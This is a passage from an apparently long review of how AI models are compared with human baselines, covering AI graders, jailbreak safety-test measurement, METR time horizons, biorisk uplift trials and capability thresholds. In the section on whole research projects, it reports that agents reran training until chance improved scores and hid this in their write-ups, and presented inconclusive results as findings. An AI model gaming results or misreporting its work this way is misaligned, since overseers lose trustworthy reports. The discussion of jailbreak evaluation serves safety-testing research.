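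*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* used the alternative annotator test, with a margin chosen for skilled labelers. One grader won against two of three graduate students and another won against all three, on 50 items each. The paper limits its conclusion to the two tasks it tested. It is still a mixed case because the conclusion goes from replacing one labeler to replacing "human annotation", but the limit to two tasks makes that step much smaller.

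Good practice can also mean dropping a measure. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, two human labelers and two AI graders scored each explanation, and the researchers kept the lower human score and the lower AI score. One score rated whether an agent had a sound plan for checking its explanation. On that score, the kappa between the AI graders and the humans was only 0.48, and the humans agreed with each other less than on the other scores. The researchers left it out of the official results.

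A strict rule for combining labels needs more care when it applies only to the human labelers. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of AI systems that refine scientific hypotheses, counts an error only if both labelers flag it. If each labeler independently catches 80% of real errors, both will flag only 64% of them, and a grader that caught every error would appear to raise false alarms on the other 36%. *Tiny Moves* also measures the grader's agreement with each labeler separately, which lets readers see how much the rule affects the results.

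*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* checked its two human labelers as well as its LLM judges. The labelers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.902, and their average rating was 7.9 points higher for true matches than for false ones. Comparing ratings with known answers in this way can expose an error that both labelers share.

Zubeldia and colleagues had the most limited human check in the table and described it accurately. They planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. Three AI graders voted on whether each review had caught each error. One author made the same judgments for a single astrophysics paper without knowing the graders' verdicts or which system had written the review. The author and the graders agreed on 127 of 132 decisions, a kappa of 0.914.

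In all five disagreements, the graders credited a detection that the author rejected, so the graders counted 46 detections and the author counted 41. If that pattern held throughout, the published detection rates would be about a tenth too high, though the ranking of the reviewers might hardly change. The 132 decisions also concern only 12 planted errors, so they are less informative than 132 independent decisions would be. Zubeldia and colleagues write that the check is evidence about only one paper, and that with one labeler they can't tell who was wrong when the author and the graders disagreed. They also didn't check the graders that judged false alarms, which agreed with each other much less.

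### Which AI the claim is about

A claim that describes the people carefully can still be vague about which AI system it covers. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large research database for papers that test named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding, and found 18,574. They used a language model to code the abstracts, then corrected its counts using 231 abstracts they had coded themselves. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%).

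To measure how outdated the tested models were, they used an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. They compared the best model in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests. When the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. In 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, though researchers who report the date may be more careful about which model they choose. The gap was positive under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried, and grew by about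 4 points with each year of publication.

The way researchers run a model can matter as much as its age. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26% of them from screenshots alone and 52% when it also received a structured list of what was on the screen. If people completed 40%, the same model would be below human level in the first setup and above it in the second. GPT-5.4 Mini's score fell from 26% to 16% with the list. Papers often omit such settings. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could examine, only 21.2% report whether reasoning was switched on.

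"Below human level" can mislead as much as "above human level". El Assadi and colleagues gave nine language models and people the same labeling tasks and report that the models "fall short of human performance", scoring 76.1% against 81.2% for people. Their strongest models included GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The result may still hold for those nine models, but it is weak evidence about what AI labelers can do now. A result above human level goes out of date more slowly, because a stronger successor will usually do at least as well on the same test. If it is wrong, the cause is more likely to be the people or the reference answers. El Assadi and colleagues warn that some "superhuman" scores in their study may come from models learning quirks in the labels. For example, when two people sorted scientific papers into topics, their groupings agreed no better than chance, so a model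 that reproduces the official topics may not understand the papers better than those two people do.

Someone who wrongly believes that AI is above human level may remove people from a job where they are still needed, while someone who wrongly believes it is below may dismiss a risk that newer models already pose.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions a newer model would reverse. They also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with an interval that included zero. A reader who finds a "below human level" result for an old model can't assume that a new one would pass and would need to find or run a newer test.

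## AI graders in safety tests

When a developer reports that 2% of a model's replies were harmful, the figure often comes from an AI grader. The developer sends the model a set of prompts, the grader marks each reply harmful or safe, and the developer reports the share marked harmful. Many safety tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The share of jailbreaks that work is called the attack success rate.

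High agreement with people does little to secure such a figure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and three graders each match careful human labels on 97% of the replies. Each grader then makes 30 mistakes, but they may be very different ones:

| | Harmful replies missed | Safe replies flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 20 | 10 | 1% |
| Grader B | 0 | 30 | 5% |
| Grader C | 15 | 15 | 2% |

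Grader C reports the true rate, but only because its two kinds of mistake cancel out. It misses three quarters of the harmful replies.

### Graders that see too much harm

Researchers often validate a grader on ordinary replies and then use it on replies to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines three ways the two sets of replies can differ. Attacks can distort how a reply reads, a different model may write in a different style, and some types of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognize than others.

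The researchers tried 100 harmful requests on four open-weight models, using five attack methods. One grader screened the replies, and people labeled 6,642 of those it had flagged. They judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested other graders on a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, where guessing would score 50%. The graders' overall accuracy ranged from 51% to 59%. For one grader, changing how readily it flagged replies would not have helped much, because its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack. The three differences also interacted. On replies to plain requests, the same grader was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

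These accuracies are for hard cases, because people labeled only replies that the first grader had flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals that any grader gets right. It also means the study can't show how much harm graders miss. But reported attack success rates count flagged replies, so errors on them directly affect those rates.

Some attack methods make false flags a bigger problem by trying many times and counting a success if the grader flags any reply. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 safe replies 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In one of the study's comparisons, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed.

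### A grader that found no harm

Graders can also err in the other direction, by missing compliance. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight graders sorted the same replies to jailbreaks into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. On 900 replies from one model, a small grader, Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.0% of the time. But Llama labeled none of the replies compliant, while Gemini labeled 128 that way.

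Refusals were so common that calling every response a refusal would have matched the reference grader 71.6% of the time. The small grader's kappa was only 0.451.

On 900 replies from another model, the graders' estimates of compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Their estimates of how often the model did anything other than refuse varied much less, from 38% to 61%. The three small graders gave the lowest compliance estimates, and among the other graders the highest estimate was only twice the lowest. The small graders had labeled most of the compliant replies as evasion. Some attacks present harmful content as fiction or history, and the grading instructions listed fiction as a form of evasion. Bin Safi thinks the small graders graded the presentation instead of the content. Size alone doesn't explain the errors, because a 21-billion-parameter model gave a slightly higher compliance estimate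 than a 117-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The reference grader may undercount compliance too. Four people labeled 188 replies from the two sets. Their labels imply compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the reference grader on the same replies. Weighting reduces the effective sample sizes to 59 and 33 replies, so the human rates have margins of error of about 11 and 15 percentage points.

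Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each grader uses each category, a check that needs no human labels. A grader that labels 180 replies evasive and none compliant clearly needs a closer look. The check can't catch a grader that uses every category about as often as it should but applies them to the wrong replies.

### Correcting a rate for grader error

If the grader's error rates are known, a formula can correct the reported rate. Let t be the true share of harmful replies, s the share of harmful replies that the grader catches, and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The reported rate r includes both correct and false flags:

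r = s × t + f × (1 − t).

Solving for t gives

t = (r − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders and adds a confidence interval, because s and f are estimated from a sample of human-labeled replies.

The figures for a worked example come from Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons is an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. This one sends eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first as plain prompts and then as jailbreaks. Checked against human labels, its combination of AI graders passed 16.4% of harmful replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so s is 0.836 and f is 0.379. If 1% of a model's replies are harmful, the reported rate is

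r = 0.836 × 0.01 + 0.379 × 0.99 = 0.384.

The benchmark would report 38.4% for this model, and only about one flag in 46 would be correct. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.3836 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) = 0.01.

The corrected rate is much less precise when the error rates are estimated. MLCommons had 859 human-labeled replies. Even if all had been safe, the estimate of f would have a standard error of 1.7 points. The formula roughly doubles that error, so the corrected rate would be 1% plus or minus 7 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak graders, because it divides by the difference between s and f.

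The error rates may also differ on other replies, and they must have differed here. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe replies and a larger share of harmful ones would flag at least 37.9% of any set of replies. Yet Maple and colleagues report rates of 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% for jailbreaks, which the formula converts to impossible true rates of −59% and −42%. The graders must have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of safe replies in the benchmark than in the human-labeled set. This is easy to explain for plain prompts, because the labeled replies all came from jailbreaks and an ordinary refusal is easier to judge. The reason is less clear for jailbreaks, though the labeled replies may have been unusually difficult.

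Without a value of f that fits these replies, the reported rates give only wide bounds on the true ones. If s is still 0.836, the reported 11.08% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% (if every flag is false) to 13.3% (if every flag is correct). For jailbreaks, the range is 0% to 22.3%.

A reported rate near zero can be just as uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for AI agents that handle transactions, which caught about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and argues that a reported 0% sets no limit on the true rate without human data. If a grader is known to catch 20% of failures and never raise a false alarm, a reported 2% means a true rate of 10%, and zero flags in 1,000 replies would limit the true rate to about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. But only human labels can establish the share of failures a grader catches, and if it never recognizes some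 kind of harm, grading more replies will not reveal that harm.

Measuring the share of harmful replies that a grader catches (s) takes a lot of human reading when harm is rare. If 1% of replies are harmful and the grader catches 80% of those, a person who reads 1,000 of the replies it passed will find about two harmful ones.

### Shared mistakes among graders

Adding graders helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If five people each miss 20% of harmful replies and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same reply only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵), but five copies of one model may all miss the same 20%.

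Different models fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two graders with error rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of cases that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two graders each miss 20% of harmful replies, the share that both miss is 4% plus ρ times 16%, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Independent graders would both miss 4%, and identical graders would both miss 20%. The share would be 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26.

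Gorbett and colleagues measured those correlations, which are averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it accepted a statement as true. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false statements in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Choosing a more accurate second grader therefore helps more than choosing one from another family.

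Some shared errors can be detected without labels. If two graders both accept a statement and its opposite, they are both wrong about one of them. But graders that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one will pass this check.

Other studies have found strongly correlated errors on a range of tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had a larger share of their errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared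 with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. With k graders and an average error correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, so their votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. People were not fully independent either, but their votes were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets. "Wrong" here means different from the majority of 100 people, so some of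 the models' shared errors may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction.

Unlike the tasks above, judging jailbreak replies is part of safety testing, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar pattern there. When all the other graders had misjudged a reply, the remaining grader was right only 17% to 30% of the time. For some types of request, the graders nearly all agreed with each other but contradicted the human labels. A company that treats agreement among five AI graders as five independent opinions will be far too confident in its harm rate.

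### Ranking models with an imperfect grader

The best defense of AI graders is that many tests need only a ranking. If a grader has the same error rates on models A and B, the false flags cancel when one reported rate is subtracted from the other:

r_A − r_B = (s − f) × (t_A − t_B).

With the MLCommons error rates, s − f is 0.457, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 4.6 points in the same direction. The ranking is correct as long as s is larger than f and the sample is large enough. Rare harms can require very large samples. Models with true rates of 1% and 2% would have reported rates of 38.4% and 38.8%, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require nearly 180,000 replies from each model. With a perfect grader, about 2,300 from each would be enough.

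Maple and colleagues use relative grading, dividing each model's rate of harmful replies by a reference model's, but this doesn't remove the effect of false flags. Suppose the graders catch 83.6% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. A model with a true rate of 1% and a reference model with a true rate of 4% would then have reported rates of 5.8% and 8.1%, giving a ratio of 0.71 instead of 0.25. The model would still rank as safer than the reference, but it would be graded "Good" instead of "Very Good". Maple and colleagues acknowledge that grader error may not cancel because it may vary between models, attacks and hazards.

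Such variation can reverse a ranking. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. Llama Guard, a safety grader from Meta, rated a small DeepSeek model the most vulnerable of the five, with an attack success rate of 83.3%, while a GPT grader rated it the least vulnerable, with 26.6%. In a sample of replies, the GPT grader agreed with human labels on 91.3% of one model's replies but only 13.4% of the DeepSeek model's. Llama Guard's false-flag rate ranged from 0% to 60% across the five models.

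Graders can also make more errors on less safe models. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, had one person recheck about 80 replies from each of twelve models. The kappa between the grader and this person fell from 0.91 for the most robust models to 0.71 for the least robust, and its correlation with the attack success rate was −0.96. Each value is imprecise, since a kappa of 0.91 for a robust model means roughly one disagreement in 80 replies, but the least robust model had about eleven disagreements, too large a difference to put down to chance. One likely reason is that less robust models produce fewer plain refusals and more replies that are hard to classify.

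Pal also examined which conclusions would hold despite these errors. The large gap between small and large models remained even when Pal treated every incoherent reply as a failed attack. A smaller finding, that jailbreaks increase the odds of a harmful reply slightly more for small models, nearly disappears if the grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The lowest reported rates of harmful replies to plain prompts were 1.8%, and a false-flag rate of 1.8% would account for them entirely.

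Researchers can check directly whether a grader makes similar errors across the conditions they compare. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that include an image. A person labeled 250 replies to four versions of the image, and the sample deliberately included many borderline replies. The grader and the person agreed on 80.0% of the 250 replies, with a kappa of 0.594.

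| Image version | Replies labeled | Attack success, grader | Attack success, person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 52.2% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 59 | 61.0% | 57.6% |
| 4 | 58 | 58.6% | 62.1% |

The grader's rate was 7 points too low for version 1 and 3 points too high for version 3, so it exaggerated the difference between them by about 11 points. An equal error in every row would have left the differences between versions unchanged. On the most affected model, the grader had put the difference between versions 1 and 3 at 34 points. If the same errors apply there, about 23 points remain, and the main conclusion holds.

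The check is too small to show that the errors are alike. With about 60 labels per version and disagreement on one label in five, the 11-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 5 points would take about 600 labels per version.

Even a large check of this kind compares the grader only with human judgment, so the popular-answer grader, which repeats the mistakes most labelers make, would pass easily. The labels may also measure something other than harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people marked a reply harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked. Those labels can show how often a model tries to help with a harmful request, but measuring how much damage its replies could do would require evidence on whether the instructions work.

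## Human-level capability in risk assessments

Developers also compare models with people when they test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or doing AI research unsupervised. In these tests, a mistake in the human baseline has the opposite effect from when a model is offered as a grader.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The result looks very different depending on which people it is compared with:

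| Human baseline | If the model is offered as a supervisor | If the model is tested for danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried non-specialists, 40% | Looks qualified, although specialists do better | Looks more capable than people |
| Specialists with normal working time, 65% | Looks slightly worse than a specialist | Looks close to a specialist |
| Best answers from a team of specialists, 95% | Looks unfit to replace even one specialist | Looks far below experts |

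A weak human baseline makes the supervisor look safer and the potentially dangerous model look more dangerous. An unrealistically strong baseline can hide a risk, because an amateur who would score 20% alone could gain a lot from a model that scores 60%.

The burden of proof reverses too. A company that wants to use a grader has to show that it isn't much worse than a person, but a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to show that the model falls short of some level. The developer therefore has to look at the upper end of the interval around the model's score. A small sample should count against the claim that the model is safe, just as it should against a claim of non-inferiority.

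### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by how long tasks take people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

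METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. A fourth person who gives up after 10 hours doesn't change this. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

Each agent attempts every task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

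P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the length of the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This h is the 50% time horizon. With h at 8 hours and β at 0.7, an agent has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore only 2 hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and the agent usually completes tasks several times faster than a person would. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks at the horizon length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

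METR times people who are new to each task, so it compares them with new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knows the project would often finish sooner. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria that software can check, and METR has found that agents do much worse when someone judges their work as a whole. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent can do a professional's day of work.

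### Why a long horizon is not a human-level claim

A 50% horizon of 8 hours doesn't show whether an agent is as reliable as people on 8-hour tasks, because people also fail at some of them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online analysis, argues for comparing agent and human success rates at each task length. METR has given little weight to its data on human reliability because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

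A small change in the human data can greatly shift the task length at which the two success curves cross. Suppose an agent's log-odds of success are 1 higher than people's on one-minute tasks, and this gap shrinks by 0.05 with each doubling of task length. The curves cross after 1/0.05 = 20 doublings, at about 17,000 hours. If better pay raised people's log-odds by 0.5 at every length, the curves would cross after 10 doublings, at about 17 hours.

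The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a human-relative horizon of 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. The same assumption moves the projected date of human-level reliability only from early to late 2026. A human-relative horizon is the right quantity for a human-level claim, but the existing human data are too weak to support such a claim.

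The ordinary horizon is steadier, though it also depends on the people timed. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the context, which makes models look more capable. Leaving out failed human attempts makes models look less capable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that horizons rose by 28–47% when failures were taken into account. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger participants took the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

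Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

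### The November 2026 figures

By early 2026, METR's tasks were barely hard enough to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there were few very long tasks and that, for many of them, the time a human would need was a guess. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

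*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If the 27-hour estimate were off by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. An error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months, but it could change whether a model is judged to have passed a fixed threshold today.

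Human baselines take more work to collect for longer tasks. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if nobody failed. Much of research also has no answer that software can check, so METR added tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models designed evaluations that METR's staff did not find useful in any case, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are still "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it.

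The only standard for philosophical arguments is somebody's judgment. METR may want to measure the ability to match that judgment, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is a different kind of evidence.

### Whole research projects

Two studies in 2026 gave agents an open research question and let them run the project. In both, the agents did far worse than their results on checkable tasks would suggest.

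*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The standard was SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or could search the internet.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and at similar running times it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. In Owen's full report, Fable 5 achieved 2%, too little to count as an improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up made this clear. A laboratory that accepted the agents' own accounts would have believed they had succeeded.

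Two newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so both finding an idea and implementing a known one were difficult.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

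The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas resembled the human authors' ideas. But they tested the ideas on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, then presented inconclusive negative results as findings. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding software, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

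The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approach to the question, so they may have been too harsh. But this probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems and didn't recommend acceptance in dozens of rounds.

The human standard in both studies is very high. Epoch AI compared its agents with one method that had worked well enough to publish. Nobody gave a group of researchers the same 3,000 GPU-hours, and most of them would probably not have invented anything as good as SDPO. The NeurIPS authors had worked on their questions for months. Conference standards are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The studies are good evidence that these agents could not replace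 a successful research team, but they do not show how the agents compare with an ordinary researcher who has a week.

Data from inside companies point in the same direction as the two studies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with horizons on the work that employees at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At 80% success, the projections are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. The size of these ratios is doubtful because the projections are estimates and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but only a very large error would remove the gap entirely.

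A model can also speed up research without being able to finish a project alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model adds to what people do alone, and it covers only one task with a clear score. But comparing people randomly assigned to different models comes closer to measuring the risk than comparing a model with a person does.

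### Experts and novices in biology

In biology, testing a model against experts can give very different results from a trial of people with AI help. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions chosen to fit their own specialties, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

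A score of 22% from specialists in their own field is surprisingly low. Some of them may have lacked the time or motivation to do their best, and some of their answers may have been defensible even though they didn't match the answer key. Either would make the human baseline too low and the model look more dangerous than it was. Even so, a model that scores twice as high as specialists on the same test clearly knows a lot about laboratory work.

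*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether such knowledge helps novices. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble a procedure for producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks.

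The difference is not statistically significant, but a risk assessment also depends on how large a benefit the trial can rule out. The 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

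The results of the test and the trial are compatible. A novice may not know what to ask, may not recognize a good answer and may lack the manual skill to follow it. Someone with laboratory training has fewer of these problems and could benefit more than the novices did. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what today's models can add.

### What the thresholds ask for

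Under safety policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, developers must take further precautions when their models reach specified levels of ability. The policies' wording has varied, and each version requires different evidence.

| Policy | Threshold, in short | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | The job's real tasks, done to the standard expected of such staff |
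| OpenAI, 2025 | The model is worth as much as giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Research output with and without the model |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Novices' results with and without the model |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | The rate of progress and its causes |

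All four thresholds require the outcome reading. A model beating experts on a test can be a useful warning for any of them, but it can't show whether the model has reached the threshold. "Expert-level" would be an especially poor threshold by itself. On the virology test, it could mean matching the average expert's 22% or the best expert's much higher score, and neither score measures what a novice could do with the model.

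The entry-level researcher is a better-defined standard because an employer knows what it expects from one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) used a similar standard to test six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the group's standard for employees. People still have to decide whether the work is good enough, so this evidence is partly a panel's opinion. A model that fails at a tenth of an employee's duties also falls short of full automation, even if it does the rest far faster than any employee.

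A threshold based on speed avoids that weakness. Cotra (2026) explains Anthropic's current version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause. The human baseline is therefore a past rate of progress, so nobody has to decide which researchers are typical.

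METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval, so the estimate alone can't establish that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra thought it had. Outsiders can't fully check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the public part relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores.

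On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allowed this because it included the words "or expect". That wording is a sensible precaution, since a developer that waited for a narrow interval might confirm the acceleration only after it had happened.

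Whether almost the same models meet a threshold can depend on how it is worded. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. That is a reason to say the model falls short of a threshold about replacing researchers, but its developer had reached a threshold about speed by November. Google has separate levels for automating AI research and for accelerating it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google listed both as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon.

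### A scale of human expertise

In a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place models and people on one scale. It extended a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the results of many benchmarks. The lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models.

| Score on the scale | People or model |
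|---|---|
| 4.53 | Top performers |
| 2.97 | Domain experts working as a committee |
| 2.81 | GPT-5, the highest-scoring model in the data |
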